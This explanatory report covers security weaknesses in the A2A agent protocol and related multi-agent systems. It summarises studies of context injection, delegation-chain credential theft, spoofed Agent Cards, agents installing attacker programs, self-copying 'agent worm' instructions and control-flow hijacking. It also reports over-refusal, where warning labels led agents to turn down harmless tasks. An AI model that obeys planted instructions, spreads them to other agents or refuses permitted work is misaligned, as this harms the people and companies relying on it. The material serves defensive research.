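A developer, amit-raut, has reported the same problem in an A2A software development kit. In a proposed change titled *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, amit-raut says that version 0.3.25 accepts a context identifier without checking ownership, and rates the problem's severity 8.6 out of 10. So at least one widely available implementation did what Lotfi and colleagues read the specification as allowing. That version predates A2A 1.0, and a page listing the proposal shows it as still open.

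### Identity lost along a delegation chain

Each A2A login covers one hop, and messages have no field for the person or company that started the chain, so an agent knows only its immediate caller. This is enough between two parties, but it causes problems when an agent further down the chain needs a credential.

Suppose the haulier's agent has to log in to the filter company's booking system to reserve an unloading slot, so it sets its task to "authentication required". The supplier's agent passes the request back to the purchasing agent, which shows it to an employee of the filter company. The request appears to come from the purchasing agent. It doesn't name the haulier's agent or show how many agents it came through, and it would look the same if the supplier's agent had made it up. The employee obtains a credential and sends it down the chain, where the supplier's agent can keep a copy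 and use it long after the filters have arrived. The booking system's operator can't catch this either, because A2A doesn't tell it who started the chain or which agent wants access.

Section 7.6.3 already requires agents to protect credentials obtained this way. But if a request doesn't identify the agent that made it, nobody can link the credential to that agent.

Lotfi and colleagues propose adding a signed token that names the originator and the agents in the chain, and requiring (as a MUST) that every "authentication required" signal carry this information. The credential should work only at the intended service and only for an agent that can prove it holds a particular secret key, so the supplier's agent would gain nothing by keeping a copy.

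Other researchers had already proposed parts of this repair. Liu and Yuan (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens*, described how to record the chain of A2A calls in an existing type of OAuth token. They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, but it expired in April 2026. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposed a token that grows with each delegation, recording who passed on the task and narrowing what the next agent may do. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, neither mandatory narrowing of permissions nor signed delegation chains had reached production use.

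In a November 2026 test, *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) shows what such a token has to contain. The test version runs on top of A2A without changing the core protocol. In its example, an insurance claim passes from a client program to a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. Each request carries the sender's signature. A separate record travels along the whole chain and holds the original permission, the path, an expiry time and a one-time number that prevents reuse.

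The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including altered amounts, expired permissions, forged senders and repeated requests. The fifteenth tested only the path check. The researchers added the right to approve a reimbursement to the permissions that the patient's agent gave the hospital's agent. The check accepted this because it compared the list of agents with the expected one but didn't compare the permissions at one hop with those at the next. An outsider couldn't have exploited this flaw on its own, since changing the record also requires a secret key.

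The hospital's agent did have that key, because every agent that created or checked the record shared it. In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent raised the claim limit from €120 to €9,000 and recomputed the record's protection, and the insurer's agent accepted the claim. The record showed that someone with the key had written it, but not that the patient had agreed to €9,000. Donno and colleagues conclude that a stronger design needs to verify the originator's own authorisation and ensure that each agent can only reduce the permissions it passes on.

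Lotfi and colleagues' proposed token would identify the originator, but their description doesn't explicitly require permissions to shrink along the chain. With the token alone, the filter company could see that its payment request went through the supplier's agent, but that agent might still have passed on more authority than it received. The overhead of the extra checks looks modest. In Donno and colleagues' test, the complete set took a median of about 5 milliseconds to process and increased the data from 513 to 3,870 bytes, but the test ran on one computer and left out network delays.

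### Skill claims that nobody verifies

A2A has no way to check whether an agent has the skills listed on its Agent Card. Suppose a company advertises an agent that inspects ventilation plans for fire safety, but the agent can't do this. A purchasing agent finds the card, logs in and sends the plans of an office tower. The remote agent keeps the plans and returns an invented inspection report. This breaks no A2A rule, and the purchasing agent may pass the report on to other agents that rely on it.

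A signed card doesn't prevent this. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a software vendor, explains that a valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent is safe or reliable. The company whose agent reads the card also has to decide which signing keys to trust, which seems to be the subject of the other discovery finding, the key trust gap. A signature can include the web address of the matching key. If a client trusts any such address, an impostor can sign a false card with its own key and supply that key's address, and the signature will look valid.

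Lotfi and colleagues propose closing the skill gap by having a third party sign a statement about an agent's skill, tied to the agent's identity, its key and a period of validity. The statement would be optional for agents, but clients would have to verify a valid one before delegating a sensitive task. Clients would have to get the third party's key from a source they already trust, never from the agent's card.

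Somebody would have to run such a certification service, and clients would have to agree on whom to trust. Certification is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave later, because the operator can replace the model or the instructions after the test. Lotfi and colleagues accept that their repair doesn't cover behaviour at run time. Similarly, an ordinary website certificate shows that a shop controls its web address but not that it will deliver the goods. No message format can ensure that a company describes its own agent truthfully, so unattested skills is the weakest of the three findings as a criticism of A2A in particular.

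### What the models and the counts show

Lotfi and colleagues checked these three findings with formal models. For context ownership and skill claims, they used Alloy, which searches small arrangements of objects for one that breaks a stated rule. For delegation, they used TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes step by step, and TLC, a program that explores the possible sequences of steps. In each model, the software found a case in which the security property failed despite A2A's existing protections. When the team added the proposed repair, the property held.

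This is good evidence that the weaknesses follow from the rules as the team modelled them, but it can't show that the models match the specification. If AGNTCY is right that section 13.1 covers every operation, a model that applies it only to tasks would produce a counterexample that the real text may rule out. Such tools also search within set limits, so a repair that holds for a few agents may need more work before it is reliable for a large network. The team hasn't modelled the other eight findings. Formal models also don't show how often an attack would succeed against running agents, which benchmarks such as Li, Chu and colleagues' *A2ASecBench* (2026) try to test.

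The tool's five search runs produced 17 different candidate weaknesses, and its automated check accepted 16 of them. The three authors who reviewed those 16 confirmed 11, marked one as a duplicate and overturned four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. The automated check therefore did little of the filtering, and the result rests mainly on the judgement of people who had built the tool. A review by outsiders, ideally including someone who helped to write the specification, would do much to show how reliable the 11 findings are.

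The paper reports a precision of 73.3%, which is the share of non-duplicate accepted candidates that turned out to be real (11 of 15). It also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision P with recall R, the share of all real weaknesses that the tool found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 84.6% with precision of 73.3% implies recall of 100%. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's weaknesses, so the team can only have measured recall against the tool's own 17 candidates. The tool counts as having missed nothing because the automated check rejected only one candidate, and the reviewers agreed with that rejection. Weaknesses outside those 17 don't enter the calculation, so the F1 score doesn't show how many remain undiscovered.

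The team also ran the tool's first two stages on 14 older protocols for which other researchers had already drawn up state machines. Even when a language model matched labels that were worded differently, the tool recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If it missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, weaknesses that depend on the missing ones would have been hard to find.

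Lotfi and colleagues classify their eleven findings by STRIDE, whose categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. None of the findings falls under repudiation, which means that a party can later deny what it did. Yet *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that A2A doesn't require the audit records that would settle such a dispute. If the specification doesn't state this as a security goal, Lotfi and colleagues' definition excludes it, but a supplier that denies having accepted an order is still a problem for the filter company.

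The tool looks better when compared with an ordinary language model. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks under the same conditions. Two runs produced nine candidates, and the check rejected all of them, mostly because the model had overlooked a rule that already prevented the attack. The tool used the same model in its search, so the state machine probably explains the difference, but the comparison is uneven because the tool had five runs and the model alone had two.

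### Earlier analyses and other protocols

Lotfi and colleagues call their work the first systematic security analysis of A2A and say they know of no earlier study that modelled it as a state machine to look for vulnerabilities. Zheng and colleagues had done something similar in June 2026, when they extracted rules from five agent protocols, turned them into TLA+ models and replayed the resulting counterexamples against real software. Their A2A model is far smaller, with six transitions, and they tested A2A software from before version 1.0. But they also found, independently, that an agent in their model can pass on a permission beyond what it received, because A2A sets no limit on further delegation. This agreement makes the delegation gap the best supported of the three findings discussed above.

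The two teams disagree about whether an agent's stated skills can be verified under A2A. Zheng and colleagues pass A2A on this check, which they call capability attestation. They may have counted the option to sign a card as sufficient, whereas Lotfi and colleagues ask whether the claims on the card are true.

Earlier studies took a broader view than these two. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the MAESTRO framework to A2A a few weeks after the protocol's release, mainly to help developers implement it securely. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) proposed changes to protect sensitive data, with a holiday booking as the example. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes these proposals as largely conceptual.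 It compares MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), using threats collected from published work and others derived from the protocols' designs. It rates twelve risks by likelihood and impact at three points: when someone sets up a system, while it runs, and when it changes. These ratings help a company decide where to look first, but they don't show that a particular sequence of permitted steps leads to harm.

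The four protocols differ in what they connect and in how much they specify in advance. The gaps below come from Anbiaee and colleagues and from Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues cover five protocols, including all of these except Agora.

| Protocol | Main design choice | Reported gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP | A host application connects an agent to servers that offer tools and data | No mandatory check that a tool comes from the intended provider |
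| A2A | Agents describe themselves on cards and exchange tasks | No limit on what an agent may delegate further |
| Agora | Agents negotiate how to communicate and share the agreed format as a document | The design assumes cooperative agents and defines no attacker |
| ANP | Agents have decentralised identities and must encrypt their messages | Weak rules on consent, audit records and withdrawal of credentials |

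ANP is the most useful comparison for A2A because it makes verified identity mandatory. But when Zheng and colleagues modelled a system that combines ANP with A2A, three of the four security properties they checked could fail. A verified identity doesn't limit what an agent may ask for or pass on, so mandatory card signing would leave most of the eleven weaknesses in place. Lotfi and colleagues' assumption of full compliance already implies this.

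### Which controls belong in the protocol?

Some specialists think the controls described above are mostly the responsibility of the companies that build and run agents. In *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a post on a site of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fu, Chen and colleagues say that A2A's design facilitates secure interaction and that the critical risks lie in implementation and use. The post credits a Google coordination team. *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*, from the authorisation software company AuthZed, says that version 1.0.0 deliberately leaves out built-in authorisation. Both companies sell security that customers add themselves, but the argument has merit. A hospital and a filter supplier need different rules about who may see what, so one fixed set of permissions would suit few users.

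Developers also may not follow the rules in a specification. MCP's specification says that servers MUST clean tool output, but Zheng and colleagues found that the official software kit they tested doesn't. They therefore distinguish violations of a MUST from missing recommendations and from protections the specification never required. Under this classification, A2A's delegation problem is a design gap rather than a rule violation. Lotfi and colleagues call much the same problem a vulnerability. The two teams agree on what can happen but disagree about how much protection a protocol should provide.

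A practical test is whether one company can apply the control alone. The filter company can give up on a task that has been waiting too long, regardless of the specification's rules on timeouts. The supplier can record who started each context, and amit-raut proposes a similar repair for the software kit. A written rule would still help with recording, because the filter company can't see inside the supplier's agent. If the specification made this a MUST, a test could at least expose a supplier that lets strangers into a context.

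No single company can repair the delegation chain. The haulier's agent has to identify itself, the supplier's agent has to pass that information on unchanged, and the purchasing agent has to be able to read it. They need a common format, and the specification is the obvious place to define one. Lotfi and colleagues would accept a standard extension instead of a change to the core text. The A2A project has opened an experimental extension for permissions requested in the middle of a task, *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (a2aproject, 2026). But companies can ignore an extension, and the chain breaks if any agent in it does not use the common format.

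Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss, to A2A's maintainers, along with the proposed repairs. The protocol's Technical Steering Committee has responded, and the researchers say they are working with it to address the problems in the specification. Their paper doesn't mention any change the committee has already made.

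## What has been shown against running agent-to-agent systems?

A gap in the A2A specification does harm only if an attacker can use it against running software. There are three kinds of evidence about whether attackers can do this. In a benchmark attack, researchers build their own system of agents and try to break it. A product flaw is a fault demonstrated in software that organisations use, preferably one its maker has confirmed and repaired. Harm in use means that a real victim lost money, data or a service. The studies and disclosures below supply only the first two kinds. They show what can go wrong and that developers outside the laboratory make such mistakes, but not that criminals are exploiting the flaws.

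### Six attacks on a sample system

Li and colleagues presented A2ASecBench at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They attacked a system built on the A2A project's own sample code from about six months before version 1.0. In this system, a user talks to a host agent, which passes work through three A2A clients to three remote agents. All four agents run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The team changed the agents' instructions, tools and Agent Cards to turn the sample into three separate systems for travel, healthcare and finance.

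The benchmark divides the risks into two classes. In supply-chain manipulation, an attacker gets a hostile agent chosen as a partner. Protocol-logic weaknesses let an attacker abuse task states or the files agents exchange. The success rates below are ranges across the three systems. The last column gives the rates after the team added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails filter.

| Attack | Class | What the attacker does | What counted as success | Success rate | With filter |
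| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Card spoofing | Supply chain | Publishes near-copies of a genuine card | An agent fails to pick the genuine card out of eleven | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Supply chain | Runs an agent with abilities that its card omits | The system doesn't notice | 100% | Not tested |
| Cycle overflow | Protocol logic | Gets agents to pass a task round in a circle | The task times out or keeps circling | 100% | 66–73% |
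| Half-open task flooding | Protocol logic | Opens many tasks that wait for an answer, and never answers | The waiting tasks pass a set limit and disrupt service | 100% | 85–91% |
| Agent-side request forgery | Protocol logic | Sends a file address that leads inside the remote agent's network | A marker text planted there comes back | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Protocol logic | Returns a result with program code hidden in it | The result, with its marker text, reaches the client agent | 100% | 91–94% |

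Some of these attacks use gaps that Lotfi and colleagues later found in the specification itself. Flooding, for instance, works because a task can stay paused forever.

An attack has to suit the system it targets. A question that leaves a travel agent waiting for a departure date would be irrelevant to a finance agent. The team therefore uses a language model to adapt each attack. Given descriptions of the attack and the system, the model writes test cases that combine the two. Other developers can use it to run the same six attacks on their own agents.

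The 100% rates are not equally informative. The request forgery result is the most convincing because the marker text left the remote agent's internal network. The team counted script injection as a success once the result arrived, whether or not a browser ran the code, and they had placed the code in a block that page software normally displays as plain text. They counted cloaking as a success if the system did not detect the hidden abilities, but the sample, as the paper describes it, has nothing that compares an agent's behaviour with its card.

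The team tested card spoofing on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 did best but still failed some of the time. The average failure rate was 82%, only a little better than the 91% expected from an agent that picked one of the eleven cards at random. This is unsurprising if the cards differ only in small details and nothing outside their text shows which is genuine. *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the security team Trustwave SpiderLabs warned in April 2025, the month of A2A's release, that an agent could attract all of a system's requests by lying about its skills.

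A system that refused all work would resist most attacks, so the benchmark pairs its attacks with ordinary tasks and scores usefulness as well as safety. The main results give usefulness scores only for cloaking. With one cloaked agent, the score fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance, and from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, a drop of almost a third. These drops are more informative than the 100% success rate because they measure what the user loses.

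The filter stood between the user and the rest of the system. It did best against request forgery, where the user is the attacker and the suspicious address is visible in the request. In script injection, the attacker is a remote agent, and the attack counts as a success before the result reaches the filter. The 91–94% rates may therefore partly reflect where the team put the filter. The main results also don't include the filter's effect on ordinary tasks, such as how much legitimate work it blocked.

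Li and colleagues then tried the attacks on other systems. All six worked against a system using the Agent Network Protocol, with success rates of 98% to 100%. Three of them applied to a system built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents, and all three succeeded every time. So the problem isn't limited to A2A. The paper also concludes that current A2A deployments lack robust safeguards, but its data don't support that conclusion. Developers publish sample code to show how a protocol works, and a company that handles patients' records would be expected to add its own protections.

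### Attacks by an agent with a valid login

A stronger test would use agent programs that people already run. An agent program here is the software around the model that passes it messages and carries out its actions. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) tested three of them: hermes-agent, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Each was run with five Chinese models (Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi-K2.7-Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.3), for 15 combinations.

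The attacker in these tests is another agent with a valid A2A login, and it breaks no protocol rule. It sends what looks like a routine maintenance task, which would have the target install a small program on its own computer. The program then exchanges commands and files with the attacker directly, so the target's model gets only one chance to refuse. Han used decoy files instead of real secrets and tried three versions of the attack 20 times on each combination, 900 attempts in all.

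Han also recorded what stopped each attempt:

- The model refused in 451 attempts (50.1%).
- It carried out part of the task and then stopped of its own accord in 124 (13.8%).
- It complied, but the agent program blocked the action, in 82 (9.1%).
- The decoy files reached the attacker in 243 (27.0%).

A single success rate would hide large differences between programs. In one version of the attack, with Kimi-K2.7-Code as the model, OpenClaw lost no files even though the model complied in all 20 attempts, because the program's own rules blocked the model's actions. Claude Code, with the same model, lost the files every time. Blocking is not a complete defense, because the model often tried to reach the same result another way after a program refused one action.

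### What a label on the message changed

The attacker got the files in 12% of attempts on hermes-agent, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. Han attributes much of this difference to the "envelope", the text that an agent program puts around a message before the model reads it. The envelope in hermes-agent labels each A2A message as coming from an untrusted remote agent and warns the model not to follow instructions inside it. OpenClaw's envelope only says that the message came over A2A. Claude Code doesn't support A2A, so Han had to add the connection, and the model saw no label.

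To test this explanation, Han changed the label on hermes-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a combination that had refused one version of the attack 20 times out of 20. With a more neutral label, the attacker got the files in 12 of 20 attempts. The wording clearly mattered here, but the new label both removed the warning and described the message as routine, and that reassurance may account for some of the 12 successes. Han had chosen this combination because the three programs differed most on it, so the effect is probably smaller elsewhere.

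A second preprint, *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), tested the same two labels on all three programs. The strong label is the warning from hermes-agent, plus a matching notice in the model's standing instructions. The weak label identifies the message only as having come over A2A. In half of the 1,200 attempts, the attacker also added a false statement that the message came directly from the user. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 attempts in which the model did not fully refuse.

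| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label, forged origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| hermes-agent | Not measured | 72% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label helped on every program when the attacker didn't forge the origin. Forgery undid much of the benefit on Claude Code and about half of it on hermes-agent, but made no clear difference on OpenClaw. The agent program doesn't need to rely on the forged line, because it received the message through the A2A connection, but the model gets both claims about the origin as plain text and has to infer which is true.

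Memory had a larger effect than any label. Han gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a stored record of an earlier attack of the same kind and ran 320 attempts in four configurations. Without such a record, the model had failed to refuse 40% of the time. That share rose to 81% when the record described a successful attack and fell to 6% when it described a failed one. An agent that has carried out a harmful task may therefore be easier to attack again, even with a strong label.

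The benefit of the labels is less certain than it appears from the table. Han repeated the first preprint's test of OpenClaw, and the attacker got the files in 73% of attempts, up from 35%, although none of the five model makers had announced a new release in the meantime. In a smaller check, Han alternated between no label and the weak label within one day. The weak label still did better, by 10 percentage points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, but chance could explain differences of that size.

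The check left out the strong label, which had reductions of 56 points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The same measure had shifted much less between the two preprints, by 23 and 8 points respectively, so drift alone probably doesn't explain the reductions.

The warning can also stop agents from completing harmless tasks. Han gave the agents several such tasks, including registering a calculator tool. OpenClaw completed every task with or without the strong label. On Claude Code, the label cut completion of the calculator task from 95% to 15% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 100% to zero with GLM-5.3, while MiniMax-M3 still completed it every time. If a filter company used such a label, its purchasing agent might turn down requests from genuine suppliers.

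### What the test bed leaves out

Any agent with a valid login could ask Han's targets for anything. A real company might let a supplier's agent quote prices but not request new software, and then this attack would need a login with wider permissions. Han calls the measured rates an upper bound for systems without such limits. But the attacks followed fixed scripts, which Han designed to produce a mix of outcomes rather than to succeed as often as possible. An attacker who adapted to the target's replies might do better than the measured 27%.

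Both preprints have a single author. The attacking agent and the judge used the same DeepSeek model. Han had the judge assess each attempt twice, and people settled cases where the two verdicts differed or the judge couldn't decide. With only 20 attempts for each combination and version, small differences between combinations mean little. The test also involves only one attacking agent and one target, so it doesn't show whether a compromised target would compromise others.

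### The same flaw in unrelated products

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, examined other organisations' MCP servers. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed the same type of flaw after he reported it, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five US federal servers still had open findings in early October.

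The flaw is server-side request forgery, the same type of attack as A2ASecBench's request attack. An MCP server takes an address from an agent and sends a request there without checking where the address leads. Anyone who can influence the agent can use the server to reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders.

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, which followed redirects without checking the network address they led to. Google's advisory rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity, and the fix adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. Rapid7, a security company, fixed a similar flaw, rated 2.7, in September.

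In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural. If so, he predicted, teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. The five fixes support his prediction, but Stanciuc's account of the JPMorgan case suggests a more ordinary cause. The bank's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked addresses against an approved list, and the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers. The server's developers knew about the check but left it out of one tool, which can happen in any web software.

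### Is it a new kind of attack?

Some news reports describe these cases as attacks that spread from agent to agent. Infobae, an Argentine news site, compares them to an office in which one employee receives a false order and colleagues carry it out because they trust the sender. An agent passes on a malicious instruction as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out, though it might have refused the same instruction from an unknown source. Mohiuddin calls the general pattern "protocol pivoting", in which an attacker gets in through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to gain abilities that only the second one offers. For example, an instruction might enter through MCP and then pass to other agents through A2A.

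Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec thinks that agents passing malicious commands to each other through MCP is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an October 2026 article on the Russian site iXBT. He has a good case about the entry point, because the attack in the scenario the reports describe starts with planted text, even though that text is then passed to a second agent.

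Unlike "prompt injection", Mohiuddin's term does draw attention to the handover between protocols, which may go unchecked even when each protocol checks its own inputs. A French article on the disclosures, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, likens this to guarding two doors but not the corridor between them.

The known fixes don't settle the dispute because they don't concern the handover. Google's and Weaviate's fixes each restrict where one piece of software may send requests. Google's works regardless of what the agent has read or how many agents passed the text along. Showing that protocol pivoting is a separate problem would require a case in which an MCP server and an A2A agent each apply their own checks correctly and the combination still fails. The fixed flaws are good evidence of weak checks between agents and tools, but much weaker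 evidence about trust between agents, which made the headlines.

### Agents that can pay

In *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* ("Your AI agent may send money to the wrong place"), Antipov (2026) reports that a researcher at Ariel University in Israel found 33 flaws in software that agents use to buy services. Eleven were in CoralOS, eight in Fetch.ai's uAgents and 14 in version 0.2.0 of the reference implementation of AP2, Google's payment protocol. A reference implementation is example software that shows developers how a protocol should work.

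The most serious attack chain Antipov describes combines three flaws in CoralOS. The platform accepted a service's description from an outside directory without checking its signature, put the agent's secret into the address of a web request, and trusted whatever payment address the remote server returned. Together, these flaws let an attacker take over an agent's session and redirect its payment. In uAgents, a false directory could send messages to an attacker's server. The AP2 flaws included weak checks on who receives a payment, and tokens that appeared in diagnostic logs. Eleven of the 14 came from the protocol itself or recurred in versions written in other programming languages.

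The study separates structural attacks, which use faults in the software or protocol, from semantic attacks, which are meant to mislead the model. Its test suite, AIP-Bench, determines the outcome from facts such as the wallet address and log entries rather than another language model's judgment. Using a better model doesn't help against structural attacks, which succeeded every time except when they needed two requests to arrive at almost the same moment.

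The success of semantic attacks depended heavily on the model. In 1,440 trials with malicious instructions in a payment service's description, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed every time, Mistral Large almost every time, and GPT-4o in 68% of attempts. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. The sample system in A2ASecBench runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A2ASecBench says that better instructions to the host agent would reduce request forgery and script injection, so the model's behaviour plays a part in those attacks. A more resistant model might therefore have lowered some of the paper's 100% rates.

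The payment study is a preprint that had not passed peer review when Antipov wrote about it in July 2026. The researcher had told CoralOS, Fetch.ai and Google about the flaws on July 6 and planned to publish the code details on October 4, after allowing 90 days for repairs. The study is more realistic than an attack on a purpose-built demonstration because the flaws are in software that others have released. Still, the evidence in July came from the researcher's own tests, whereas Google had confirmed and repaired the flaw that Mohiuddin found.

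### Why these results give no frequency

These success rates measure the share of researchers' attacks that worked, so they can't be converted into a frequency of attacks on companies. The risk to the filter company also depends on how often anyone tries to attack it, which benchmarks don't measure. Severity ratings don't measure it either, since they grade how bad a flaw could be.

Mohiuddin's fixes come closest to a count of real systems, but he was looking for one flaw. To estimate how common it is, he would need a sample of MCP servers chosen without regard to the flaw, including those without it. Even then, the result would describe agents' connections to tools rather than to other agents. For A2A, the number of published Agent Cards doesn't show how many agents accept tasks from strangers or can spend money.

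A small number of reported losses wouldn't be reassuring either. Infobae points out that an attack may leave no obvious sign if every agent in the chain works as designed. In the case of the false bank account, the filter company might discover the theft only when the supplier asked for its money, and might then blame a clerical error.

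## How does an attack on one agent reach the others?

Han's tests ended with one compromised agent. What happens next depends on the messages that agent sends, the notes it saves, and the work it can ask other agents to do. Researchers have tested several ways the damage can spread, none of which depends on A2A's own rules. Agents may copy a malicious instruction, pass a request to an agent with more power, or combine pieces that are harmless separately. A group of agents may also reach a false conclusion together, or share private data that no user sees.

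### Instructions that agents copy

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. The equivalent for agents is a text that leads an agent to do something harmful and to send the same text to other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites two early papers on this from 2024, *Here Comes the AI Worm* by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi and *Prompt Infection* by Lee and Tiwari. Yang and colleagues also list Agent Smith as a demonstration of spread between agents. The worm in *Here Comes the AI Worm* targeted email assistants and stopped spreading once an assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

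*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more durable version of the attack on OpenClaw, one of the agent programs in Han's tests. An OpenClaw agent reads a file of operating rules every time it starts. The attack gets the agent to add two instructions to that file, one to run a small program at each start and one to pass the same instructions on to other agents. The agent then treats the attacker's instructions as rules from its owner.

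The instructions could arrive through a web page, through an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or in a direct message. The researchers tested each combination of these three routes, three harmful programs and five models 50 times, for 2,250 trials. The infected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and start again twice if it failed. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, meaning that the target saved the instructions, ran the program after a restart, and then passed the instructions on.

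| Model | Success rate | New infections per round, with five contacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.0 |

The last column comes from the following calculation. Suppose an infected agent meets *k* uninfected agents and infects each with probability *p*. On average it causes R = *kp* new infections, those agents cause R² more, and the *n*th round brings Rⁿ. If R is 2, the fifth round brings 32 infections, and if R is 4.2, it brings about 1,300. If R is 0.5, the rounds bring 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which adds up to one further infection. The spread dies out if R is below 1. With five contacts, that means fewer than 20% of attempts succeed, and even Kimi-K2.5 had twice that success rate.

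Zhang and colleagues assumed the five contacts rather than measuring them. They also tested the agents in isolation, without the usual human messages or people who might notice the attack, and they expect slower spread in practice. But the success rates may understate copying, because an agent can pass the instructions on without running the program. An operator who looked only for harmful programs would miss such an agent. When the researchers switched on OpenClaw's restrictions on running commands, no program ran, yet the agents still passed the instructions on in 70% of trials.

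Repeated attempts also raised the attacker's success rate. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%, so a test limited to one attempt would underestimate the risk.

The attack spread less reliably by direct message the further it travelled. In 90 test chains of up to five steps, it travelled an average of 3.0 steps by direct message, 4.1 by web page and 4.8 by add-on. Each model slightly rewrote the direct message when passing it on, so an order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a colleague. A web page or add-on stays the same however many agents recommend it.

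An adapted version of the attack also worked on hermes-agent, a separately written program. With the add-on route and MiniMax-M2.5, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them and doesn't load their full text at every start, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Requests that reach a more powerful agent

An attacker doesn't need to infect many agents if the first one can ask a more powerful agent to act. Yang and colleagues use this attack, called control-flow hijacking, as their worked example. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), the victim is a user who only has to ask the system to read a web page or file containing planted text. Hijacking targets the information the agents use to coordinate, which determines who does what next, whereas ordinary prompt injection targets the reasoning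 of the agent that reads the text. The planted text might lead the system to give a task to an agent that can run code, although the user never asked it to run any. Yang and colleagues add that the agents may save their plan, so the attacker's task can remain in it after the original page is gone.

The 2025 study found that hijacking succeeded even where earlier kinds of attack had failed against the same models and software. A model's resistance to planted text is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave further down the chain. Hijacking probably succeeds because the last agent receives the job from its own coordinator, which routinely sends it work. Han found that labeling a message as untrusted made models refuse more often, but the label helps only if it stays with the content. Once a legitimate agent has restated the planted text as a task, nothing marks it as coming from outside.

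This weakens the common precaution of giving few permissions to any agent that reads outside material. The filter company's purchasing agent may be unable to pay anyone, but it can ask the payment agent to pay, so it can in effect do whatever the payment agent will do on request.

Text can similarly gain authority inside a single agent. OpenClaw gives an add-on's text less authority than the agent owner's rule file, but with MiniMax-M2.5, Zhang and colleagues' add-on got its instructions into that file in 97% of trials.

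### Harmless parts that combine

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that combines an ordinary-looking phrase in the user's request with an instruction hidden in the settings of one remote agent. Neither part is meant to cause harm alone. The attack happens when the part of the request containing the phrase reaches the compromised agent. Whether it does depends on how the system divides up its work.

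In the test, a client agent splits a request into pieces, such as a flight search, a hotel booking and an account query, and sends each to a remote agent. An account query normally reaches the compromised agent with probability α. Adding the phrase to the query raises that probability by ρ, up to a maximum of 1.

The researchers used three small models (Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B) in three layouts: a star with the client at the centre, a chain, and a branching network. They ran each configuration 50 times, and tested it with neither part, each part alone, and both. They counted an attack as successful if the compromised agent's output contained a reserved marker. With both parts present, the average success rate across the three layouts was between 23% and 33%, depending on the model. It rose to 60–65% after the researchers tuned ρ and the positions of the phrase and the hidden instruction.

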